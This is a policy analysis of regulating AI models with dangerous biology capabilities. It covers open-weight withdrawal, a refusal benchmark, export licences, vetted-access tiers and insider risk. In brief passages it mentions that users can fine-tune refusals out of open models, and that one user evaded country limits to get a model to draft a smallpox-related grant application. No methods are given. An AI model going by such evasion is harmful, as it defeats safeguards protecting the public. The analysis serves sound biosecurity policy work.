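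### Why withdrawal fails after release

By the time an order removes an open-weight model's official files, people will have posted copies on other websites or shared them privately. Many will also have compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware or trained it for a new task, and given the result a new name. An authority could order websites in its territory to remove these versions, but it would have to recognise them first, and it could not identify an altered version by comparing its files with the original's.

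The developer can't help much, because it doesn't know who has copies of the model. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch, and users can train the refusals out of that version too.

The lack of monitoring is a bigger problem in biology than in cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Such attacks leave evidence on victims' computers, but the only evidence of a biological plot might be in a provider's logs, and no provider logs the use of a downloaded copy.

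The most capable open-weight models are large and need expensive hardware, so many people use them through cloud companies. A government can order these companies to stop hosting a particular model, which would reduce casual use but would not stop a state laboratory or a well-funded group with its own computers. Hardware also tends to get cheaper, so more groups could eventually run the models themselves.

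### How soon an open equivalent arrives

A government can't recall open-weight models, so it might exclude only hosted frontier models, which are usually more capable. How much time that would gain depends on how far behind the open models are. SecureBio cites an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, based on an index of general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute has put the lag at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. Neither estimate measures biology directly. The lag in biology might be shorter, because much biological knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on, or longer, because practical laboratory knowledge is harder to find in print.

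Suppose a closed model crosses a biological threshold in month 0, and a regulator starts work the same day. It spends two months evaluating the model, three in dialogue with the developer, and one hearing objections and drafting an order, which takes effect in month 6. If open models lag closed ones by four months, an equivalent has been available for download since month 4. The order then removes a model with safeguards and monitoring, while the country's residents can still download an equivalent without them.

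The table varies both assumptions.

| Lag of open models | Order takes 3 months | Order takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month before the open equivalent | 2 months after it |
| 7 months | 4 months before | 1 month before |

Even in the best of these cases, the exclusion keeps the capability out of reach for only four months. A regulator could gain time by starting before the release, as the EU's notification duty allows. But the end date depends on when the open model is released, and an order against the closed model does not change that.

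The calculation assumes that the open model matches the closed one in biology as well as in general, and that someone chooses to publish it. The lag also varies a lot around its average. Still, a government would be unwise to plan on a long lag. The closed model's test result may be most useful as a warning that an open model, which nobody can withdraw, is likely to follow within months. The government could use that time to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, and to approach the developers most likely to publish the next open model before they do.

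### How readily open models answer dangerous questions

An open model that matched a closed one in knowledge would be less worrying if it also refused dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests whether models refuse such requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed the reviewers' consensus (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

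| Set | Prompts | Subject | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The narrow range of most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

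The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. If the developer's filter blocked a request, that counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three other models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information the prompt asked for. A reply that did so counted as an answer even if it included warnings, while a reply that offered only general information counted as a refusal.

On the 398 prompts that a model should refuse for ordinary users, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by the smaller GPT-oss model at 37.1% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 at 33.4%. Some hosted models also had low refusal rates, with the Mistral models refusing about one request in ten.

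Marshall and colleagues also asked how many questions someone could get answered by trying several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions, and adding more models raised the total only to 388. Strict refusals by one company's model therefore protect the public only to the extent that the model would have given better answers than a more permissive one.

The benchmark can't show how much better they would have been, because a refusal rate measures only how willing a model is to answer. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct or would help anyone in a laboratory, so DeepSeek-V3.1 could have answered nearly everything and still got many of the important details wrong. SecureBio plans to score the quality of answers next. The tests also left out languages other than English, long conversations, and deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, so a high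 score doesn't guarantee that a model would hold up against a persistent user. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, but Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no role in its content or analysis.

An open-weight model's refusal rate describes only the version the developer published. A regulator who allowed GPT-oss onto the market because it refused requests more often than other open models would be relying on a feature that users can remove.

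Developers can also strengthen a hosted model's safeguards after release. When the team retested four hosted models in July 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous requests, up from 45.5% in its first test, and still answered almost all the harmless ones. Google had added a filter to the programming interface that applied to every user of that interface. Hosted safeguards can also weaken, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A regulator can at least demand that a hosted model's developer reverse such a decline.

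### China's draft licence for model weights

A government that wants to keep an open-weight model off its market has to act before the developer publishes it, and the developer's home government is best placed to do so. China's draft export rule of October 2026, which was open for comments until 15 November, might allow this.

Its strictest part is a ban on exporting AI tools that can carry out certain cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson report that large language models that the government deems "world-leading" could also face restrictions on overseas deployment. For these models, according to ChinaTalk, developers would need a licence to export the weights and the unpublished technology behind them. A model would qualify if it met any one of three thresholds:

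- at least 10^26 operations in training, which no released Chinese model was thought to have reached by October 2026;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four had reached;
- a place among the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, specialised abilities or how often people use it.

Accounts differ on whether these thresholds apply only to models trained on what China calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the public. The last threshold is especially vague, because the draft does not name a ranking and existing rankings often differ. A harmless model could need a licence because many people use it.

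None of the thresholds measures biological capability, so a model with one trillion parameters and alarming virology skills could fall below all three if it didn't rank high enough on other measures. Small protein and DNA models would almost certainly fall below the first two.

It is also unclear how strict the rule would be for open releases. The Straits Times reports that it would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and that exports involving open-source AI could receive automatic licences. If officials granted these licences without examining the model, the rule would record open releases but not prevent any. The form for registering exports during the consultation includes a question about transfers without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to publishing weights. ChinaTalk also notes that exempting public models gives developers a reason to publish their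 largest ones before the rule becomes final.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites a statement by the ministry that the restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. China would then control the transfer of models more tightly than their use. By contrast, the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even foreigners who only asked the models questions.

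Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba has withheld the weights of its flagship model, and Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced their models' cyber functions. Some of this caution predates the draft. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI reviewed the model for security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

Ding and Anderson do not report any similar reduction in biological abilities. But Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong in November that cyber abilities, "and soon the bio ability of the models", would become capable of doing harm. Developers may therefore try the methods they use for cyber functions on biology next. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive cyber material from training takes few resources for what it achieves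 but can't eliminate the risk.

### What the home government can stop

Anyone in the world can download weights from a public website, so a licence to export them is in effect a licence to publish them. If China refused a licence, it would keep the model out of Italy and every other country without those countries having to act, something no host government can do.

Once a model is published, its home government has no more control over it than any other government, and the Chinese draft accordingly exempts what is already public. The draft also covers only Chinese developers. If one country refused a licence, a company elsewhere could publish a similar model some months later. For general-purpose models, however, only a few governments matter. All the open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues list in their results came from American or Chinese companies, so an agreement between those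 two governments could cover most of the leading ones. It would leave out many biological design models, which come from dozens of countries.

A developer might try to escape its home government by moving abroad, so the Chinese draft requires permission before a foreign company takes control of restricted technology. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review later led to the deal being reversed.

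FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the US Commerce Department announced export controls on certain closed model weights in January 2025, citing chemical and biological weapons as one reason. The rule could have stopped a company from transferring closed weights to a buyer abroad, but it did not cover open weights. Industry groups objected that the controls, which also applied to advanced chips, would divide global supply chains and discourage the use of US technology. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

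A developer's home government may not share other governments' priorities. The Chinese draft would protect trade secrets as well as security, and ChinaTalk describes the list that the draft would extend as a source of leverage over other countries. A home government might license a model with dangerous biological abilities because it helps domestic companies win customers, or withhold a harmless one during a trade dispute.

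A host government has some influence before publication if the developer also sells services in its market. The European Commission could tell a company with substantial European revenue that it considered a planned open release a breach of the duty to reduce systemic risk, and the company would have reason to fear a fine. A similar threat had little effect in Italy because DeepSeek had no office outside China and offered its chatbot free of charge.

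### Whether developers should publish the weights

The main reason to restrict publication of a model's weights is that publication can't be undone. A developer that withholds the weights can still release them later if the fears prove exaggerated, and the delay would allow time for outside testing and for better defences against the diseases in question. The safeguards on other developers' hosted models also lose much of their value if people can get answers to almost any question from a capable open model.

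Supporters of openness can point to large benefits, including some for biology. With the weights, researchers can examine how a model works, repeat each other's experiments and adapt the model to a rare disease that no large company would work on. Hospitals can use the model on patient records without sending data to a foreign company, which was the Italian authority's main worry about DeepSeek. Shivam adds that open weights give businesses more control over costs and deployment, and that Indian companies have built products on Chinese models.

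Open models also reduce dependence on a few suppliers and on their governments. The US order of June 2026 could not have switched off a model running on a customer's own computers. This makes recalls ineffective, but it also protects users from arbitrary ones. A government's view of open weights may therefore depend on whether it expects to issue such orders or receive them. ChinaTalk also credits openness with helping Chinese companies win trust and users abroad and compete with American laboratories, although it cost them revenue.

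In computer security, releasing a model openly helps defenders as well as attackers, since both can use it to search for flaws and a company can often fix a flaw within days. This argument is weaker in biology, where defences take much longer to prepare, so giving both sides the same model could favour the attacker for months.

Most of the benefits of openness come from models that pose little biological danger, so a restriction could be narrow. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous topics from the training data, which would let developers publish the rest. The filtered version of the protein model ESM3 gives some support for this. But people who can obtain the missing data can train a model on it, as happened with Evo, so the approach works best for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

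The effect of a restriction also depends on which models are already available. Once the first open model to cross a biological threshold has given everyone a new ability, a second model with the same ability adds little, and withholding it would deprive researchers of a useful tool for almost no gain in safety. Regulators would do best to concentrate on the first release at each new level by comparing every planned open model with the best one that people can already download. That comparison must include copies with their safeguards removed, since an attacker could use those too.

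## Admitting a model for vetted users only

Regulators have more options with hosted models than with open-weight ones, because the developer of a hosted model can give different users different functions. A government can admit a hosted model on condition that the developer restricts its dangerous biological functions to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Vaccine researchers would keep the functions they need. How well this works depends largely on who checks the users, and at present developers do most of the checking.

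### A public version with less biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests went to Opus 5, which has weaker biological abilities and answered instead.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's tests indicated that Fable could give a malicious user significant uplift, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones with much precision. Waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

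Harmful and useful work can look the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's classifiers therefore also block some requests that are very likely harmless. In August the company changed the classifier to block fewer of them. It rewrote the rules for what to allow, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Users can now ask Fable about symptoms, test results and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

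A reduced version like this needs no identity checks, and a biologist still gets some answer. But its safety depends as much on the weaker model, Opus 5, as on the filter. Opus 5 drafted a grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus for a user who had evaded Anthropic's country limits. If the developer replaced Opus 5 with a newer model, the public would get more help with biology even if the filter stayed the same, so a condition of entry would have to cover both the model and the filter.

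### NTI's tiers for biological tools

A reduced version shuts out professionals, so they need a separate route to the full model. Carter and Butchello designed one for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Their framework is for biological design models, though a regulator could adapt most of it to chatbots. Its three steps are to rate the tool, set the level of access and verify the user.

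The developer rates a tool by checking it against a list of misuse scenarios, such as making a toxin more harmful or designing a genome that detection methods would miss. The rating can be higher if the tool was trained on new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. The rating determines who gets access and in what form.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a programming interface |
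|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with another molecule | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Large general protein or DNA model, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

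The ratings depend heavily on the assessor's judgement. ESM3 resembles the example at level 2, but its makers did test its designs in a laboratory, so another assessor might rate it higher. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that nobody has established best practice for rating these tools and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment.

Users of a programming interface face lighter checks because the host keeps control of the model. A host that withholds only the weights may still lose that control, because a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. If a design model takes little computing power to train, publishing its code and data gives users nearly the same access as publishing its weights.

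### A vaccine group applies

Suppose a vaccine group at a public university in Bangladesh, where Nipah virus causes repeated outbreaks, wants to use an American company's design model. The model predicts which mutations would let the virus escape a vaccine. The company trained it on the genomes of dangerous viruses and validated it with new laboratory measurements, so it belongs at level 4.

The group first asks to use the model through the programming interface. The company checks email addresses, phone numbers and affiliations. Half the group uses personal email accounts, which an automated check might reject. But the framework also allows a reasonable explanation of affiliation, and the company can check the university's website.

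Because the model is at level 4, the company must also verify each person's identity more strictly, by video call or an official document, and check that they belong to the scientific community. The company accepts publications as evidence for the group's leader, and a letter from the leader for a new doctoral student who hasn't published yet. Everyone completes a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists. The group explains that it wants to find weaknesses in a candidate vaccine, and the company grants access.

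After that, the company monitors the number and kind of requests the group makes. It would ask questions or refuse if the group suddenly made many more requests or asked for designs for an unrelated pathogen.

Six months later the group asks for the weights so that it can train the model further on unpublished sequences from a new outbreak. The company needs evidence of a specific project before it will release them. It asks for the grant documents and proof of the university's support, and speaks to a second person at the university who knows the plans. The licence forbids the group from sharing the model.

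The company might prefer to let the group do the extra training through the interface, which some interfaces allow. The company could then keep monitoring, and the group would not need its own powerful computers. But other scientists might find it harder to check the group's results. Carter and Butchello therefore want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

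These checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers make for their riskiest orders, which often require signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. Unlike a DNA supplier, the model provides only a design and no physical material.

### The developers' programmes

Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company developed Mythos access with the US government and enrolled the first participants in August 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says that all safeguards unrelated to the life sciences remain on. At that point only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though the company was working with the government to admit more, including foreign partners.

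The Bangladeshi group would therefore have had no access to Mythos in September, even if it had passed every check. US export rules could be another obstacle, because they control some unpublished information about Nipah, and Bangladesh is not a member of the Australia Group.

The difference between the versions matters to researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 use open-source tools to design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic chose the targets and the comparison, but even a much smaller improvement would save a laboratory a lot of work.

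OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for their organisation. The proposed research must fit the institution's mission, and applicants must be willing to supply more documents on request. The company released a life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme in May to sponsor vetted developers of tools for pandemic preparedness and extend access to government partners.

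Google DeepMind appears to choose its partners rather than invite applications. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the company has built more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups. Its access rules for AlphaFold 3, its protein model, resemble NTI's tiers. Anyone can use a version online, but Carter and Butchello note that only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

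Outsiders find it harder to judge what happens after a user gains access. This is partly why GovAI advises that the EU's AI Office evaluate trusted-access programmes. Commercial users also want privacy, which limits what a developer can see. Under a system that Anthropic planned to introduce in late 2026, business customers store the records of their exchanges in their own cloud accounts. Automated detection of misuse continues, but by default the customer carries out any human review. If a vetted laboratory used this system, its own staff would review their colleagues' work.

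### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

A government could instead give the restricted version to a public institution, which would use it for others or share it with approved partners. The closest existing example is the AI Biosecurity Lab that the UK announced in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reprint the government's announcement, describes the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds that the wider initiative includes another £65 million for surveillance and for countermeasures against priority pathogens.

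The companies' commitments are as follows:

- OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access to its most capable relevant models.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.
- Basecamp Research, a UK company, will provide its biological models and expertise.
- Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to provide" trusted access to its models.

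The UK biosecurity lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies. The announcement does not give the lab the power to approve models or decide which outside scientists may use them. The AI Security Institute evaluates models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the institute received extra money at the same time.

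Still, the lab shows how a government could keep the benefits of a model it did not want the public to have. A regulator could restrict a model's virology functions to the lab and let university groups bring their projects there. Public staff would then decide who was trustworthy and could watch the work.

However, the lab will depend on the companies for the models themselves. Their credits may be worth twice as much as the government's contribution, and a lab that relied on the companies would be in a weak position to argue for excluding either one's models. A government host can also deter users. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists might find it difficult to join a platform run by the US government. One said that researchers might not want to identify themselves if their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

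### Refusals, poorer institutions and private gatekeepers

The most immediate drawback of vetted access is that it turns away legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said at launch that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for biologists could be much higher. If 2% of all sessions concerned biology and the classifiers blocked every one, the average could still be below 5%. Anthropic has since reduced these blocks, and it told applicants for its rare disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for exemptions. A researcher who gets neither an exemption nor vetted access has to use the weaker model.

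Vetting also favours people at well-known institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted warned that tests of legitimacy work against newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. The framework addresses this by letting people explain unusual circumstances to a human reviewer and by offering free or cheap access through an interface. Such access can help poorer groups more than an open release does, because they may lack the computers and technical staff to run a downloaded model. But reviewers and servers cost money, and a university laboratory with high staff turnover may be unable to keep the checks going. Carter and Butchello ask research funders to pay for shared platforms.

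Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher can apply. The credits help with cost but do not give researchers access to Mythos.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the UK defence think tank RUSI, raises a different objection by asking who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and what someone can do after a refusal. It deals mostly with cybersecurity, where some researchers say they do not understand what kind of access they have received. *Before the Rules Exist*, a blog post by the company Tech Jacks Solutions, applies the same criticism to biology. It argues that because no US federal law governs who may use these abilities, a developer's private criteria could become the general standard, with no way to challenge a refusal. The post marks many of its details as unconfirmed, but this argument does not depend on them.

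The developer may also have a commercial interest in which users it admits. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory and intends to run early-stage drug programmes. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, a biotechnology company applying for access to Mythos might have to describe its research plans to a future competitor.

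In the developers' defence, someone had to decide who could use these models before any law existed, and giving everyone full access would have been more reckless. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, including the need to vet experts and manage liability. Governments are not automatically more transparent than companies. An executive order of June 2026 gives the US government early access, on a voluntary basis, to models above a classified threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the EU, where published law sets out the AI Office's powers to examine models.

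RUSI also expects countries that cannot access the leading hosted models to rely more on open-weight models, which their scientists would use without vetting or monitoring.

### Why vetting leaves an insider risk

Vetting can establish who someone is, where they work and what they say they want to do, but not what they will actually do. This leaves the insider risk that a person who has passed every check will misuse the access or let someone else use it.

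Someone with authorised access to physical pathogens has probably misused them before. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any test of identity, affiliation and expertise.

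Vetting that relies on a user's institution can fail if the institution itself is involved in weapons work. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme could have a real university post, a publication record and a grant. OpenAI's requirement that research fit the institution's mission would not help if that public mission were a cover. NTI's check with a second person at the institution could expose a researcher acting alone, but not one whose colleagues were involved.

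The risk of misuse also depends on the number of vetted users. If, for illustration, one vetted user in 100,000 attempted serious misuse each year, the chance of at least one attempt in a given year would be about 2% with 2,000 users and about 18% with 20,000. Widening access to treat smaller institutions fairly therefore increases this risk, even if the new users are as trustworthy as the existing ones.

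Developers can reduce the risk by giving each person a separate account, ending access when a project ends, and continuing to block the few most dangerous topics even for vetted users. Monitoring also helps, though an expert insider would know how to disguise a weapons project as vaccine work.

### Writing the checks into a condition of entry

A regulator could turn each step of NTI's framework into a condition the developer must meet before offering the model. The table shows possible conditions, with the Bangladeshi government as the regulator.

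| Step | Condition | Effect on the vaccine group |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | An independent body confirms the rating and reviews it after major changes | The developer cannot rate the model at level 2 to avoid the cost of checks |
| Access | The approval lists the functions closed to the public and the checks required for each | The group knows what it must show before it applies |
| Verification | The developer publishes its criteria, decides within a deadline and allows an appeal to an outside body | Personal email accounts do not end the application |
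| Use | The developer keeps records, and an auditor can inspect them | Somebody outside both the company and the university can investigate suspicious requests |

An appeal to an outside body would address much of RUSI's criticism and let an applicant show its research plans to someone other than a possible competitor. In the EU, a provider could offer terms like these during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding.

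The regulator would need to decide what happens when the developer breaks a condition. If one account wrongly gained access, suspending the restricted biological functions until an auditor had checked the system would be more proportionate than withdrawing the whole model. The public version could stay available.

A host government can more easily make a developer restrict access than grant it. Bangladesh could require a fair appeal, but if the US government limited Mythos to American organisations, the appeal body could not give the vaccine group access. If a small country set expensive conditions, the developer might also offer only the reduced version there, or not enter the market at all.

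## What one jurisdiction gains and loses by excluding a model

A country that bars a model is still exposed to pathogens made with it abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of the people who might misuse a model are inside the jurisdiction, all potential misusers are equally dangerous, and exclusion stops 80% of those inside. The total risk then falls by only 12%, because the other 85% of potential misusers still have the model. If the developer responds with safeguards that halve misuse everywhere else, the risk falls by a further 42.5 percentage points.

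| What happens | Risk that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Exclusion alone | 88% |
| Exclusion, and safeguards halve misuse everywhere else | 45.5% |
| No exclusion, but the same safeguards apply in every country | 50% |

The benefit therefore depends mostly on whether the developer changes the model worldwide. Once it has, keeping the ban removes only another 4.5 points. A ban is worth much more if the developer can avoid or end it by improving its safeguards.

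The 12% is uncertain. If half of the people stopped by the exclusion found a way around it or an equally useful model, the reduction would be 6%. Attackers may also be more likely to strike their own country, in which case residents would gain more than the total implies. This larger gain is plausible for a toxin or for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, but less so for a contagious disease.

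### Whether developers change the model everywhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the claim that companies apply a large market's rules worldwide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the claim would hold for the AI Act, then still a proposal. The paper distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies choose to sell the compliant product elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rule.

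The de facto effect is more likely if the market is too valuable to leave, its rules are stricter than other markets' rules, its regulator can enforce them, and customers can't easily take their business elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU met these conditions fairly well. The remaining condition is that making two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere, which depends on how early in development the versions have to separate.

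If a rule required developers to remove data on dangerous viruses before training, a company would have to train a second model to keep selling an unfiltered version elsewhere, so it might well sell the filtered one everywhere. But classifiers, which provide much of the biological protection on hosted models, can be added to a finished model and switched on only for European users. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a similar case in which Tesla, to comply with European rules revised in 2018, used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver assistance system in Europe and left cars in other countries unchanged.

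A company might still prefer to offer a single version worldwide. Customers and employees may object if it protects Europeans better than everyone else, and when a few large companies dominate a market, they can all adopt the stricter standard without losing business to one another. Siegmann and Anderljung note that the large platforms applied an EU code on illegal hate speech worldwide. However, strict biology filters turn away legitimate researchers in every country where they operate, and the more users they cover, the more researchers they turn away.

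Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it in the jurisdiction. Making a separate version with the required safeguards for that market would cost €100 million a year, while applying the safeguards worldwide would cost €1 billion in lost biology customers. The developer would make the separate version, and people elsewhere would keep using the version without the safeguards. If the regulator accepted only worldwide safeguards, the developer would lose €1 billion by complying and €2 billion by leaving, so it would comply. If the market brought in only €500 million, the developer would leave.

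The AI Act might support such a demand, since it requires providers to reduce systemic risks to the EU, and a pathogen made elsewhere could pose one. Developers would probably reply that the Commission has no authority over what they offer in other countries, and the Act does not clearly settle the point.

The other route, through governments that copy the law, has been slow. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as the exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concludes that "experimentalist governance", in which authorities try out rules and learn from one another, describes the Act's influence abroad better than the Brussels effect does.

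Copying the Act might also do little to reduce biological risk. The Elcano Royal Institute points out that the Act covers biological weapons only through general duties on risk management and incident reporting. Its drafters could rely on other European laws and on international conventions, but a country that adopted only the Act would not get those. It would also need something like the EU's Code of Practice, which specifically names biological attacks.

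### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies can also respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by researchers at GovAI, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Euronews (2026) reports that at least 11% of the releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK.

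Regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in the dataset, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*, a Croatian summary. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate among the four companies. Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late. Models that handle images, sound or video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

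The companies' explanations mostly concern personal data. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta blamed "unpredictable" privacy rules for its decision to withhold versions of Llama that work with several types of content. Meta still planned to release them in the UK, which has similar data protection law. The GovAI researchers attribute the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

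The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays by May 2026, though Figueiredo (2026) reports that they warned enforcement could create new barriers. The Commission could not fine providers or order recalls until August 2026. The researchers also had to judge the causes of delays from public sources, including the companies' own accounts, and a company may prefer to blame regulation for a delay that had commercial causes.

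None of these cases is known to concern biology, but they give reason to doubt that a European rule will change a model everywhere. When Meta withheld Llama from the EU, people elsewhere could still use it. In the invented example, a biological rule with that result would bring the 12% reduction but not the further 42.5 points. But most releases reached Europe on time, and the British comparison suggests that clear guidance can prevent some delays. A biological rule would probably keep out fewer harmless models if developers knew in advance which test results a model needed for entry.

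Excluding a model could also leave the Commission with little information about it, even as people abroad continued to use it. The Commission can demand documents and test access from the provider of a model on the EU market, but it would have to ask a developer that stayed out of that market to provide them voluntarily.

### Europe's efforts to get Mythos 5 and Astra

For much of 2026, European officials sought access to one of the most capable models, Anthropic's Mythos, rather than trying to keep it out. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and limited access to selected institutions. After lobbying from the EU, it offered access in late May to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then negotiated for months over what kind of access ENISA would have, and the US restrictions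 of June complicated the talks.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Benin Web TV's *IA : l'ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released a week earlier. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either, according to an unnamed source cited by Business Standard, although the institute had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

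The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the access. It might have struggled to demand that access, because a model reserved for selected partners may not have been on the EU market. Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

ENISA's tests illustrate why a government might want a model that it would deny to the public, though they probably revealed little about biology because ENISA works on cybersecurity. *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) describes the EU as wanting both to assess the models and to improve its own security. Attackers abroad can still use a model that a country has excluded, so the country's defenders need to know what those attackers could do with it. In biology, a public laboratory could use the model to look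 for gaps in DNA screening, or to design vaccines against the pathogens that the model makes easier to build.

A government can exempt a laboratory from its exclusion order, but it can't easily force a foreign developer to supply the model. A company that has just lost its customers in a country has less reason to help that country's government, so there is a case for negotiating the laboratory's access before announcing the exclusion. Exempting military use may be legally simpler in the EU, because the AI Act leaves defence to the member states. But other governments might suspect a military laboratory with a dangerous biological model of doing offensive work, so outside inspection would be useful.

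### Leicht's case for importing the best models

The policy writer Anton Leicht would see broader dangers in excluding a model. In *Import Imperatives*, he argues that "middle powers", meaning countries other than the United States and China, cannot build leading models themselves because they lack enough capital, energy, chips and talent, and the leaders are adding computing power too fast for others to catch up. He therefore wants these countries to import the best models under long-term agreements backed by their governments.

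Leicht argues that competition makes even a slightly weaker model inadequate. Companies with inferior AI may lose business to foreign rivals. Filings and legal challenges produced with better AI may overwhelm government offices. Attackers, including those who want biological weapons, may use models that are stolen, stripped of their safeguards or published openly, so a country with weaker AI would be at a disadvantage in defending itself. Leicht thinks the odds of needing the very best model are high enough that a responsible government should not give up access, though he does not claim that every use will require it.

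A jurisdiction can exclude one model for its biological abilities and still have access to advanced AI. A bank or a tax office doesn't need help with virology, so if the developer offers a version with those functions blocked, as Anthropic does with Fable, most of the economy loses very little. Even if the whole model becomes unavailable, many users can switch to a competitor's. Cornelißen advises companies to build their software so that they can replace a model just by changing settings.

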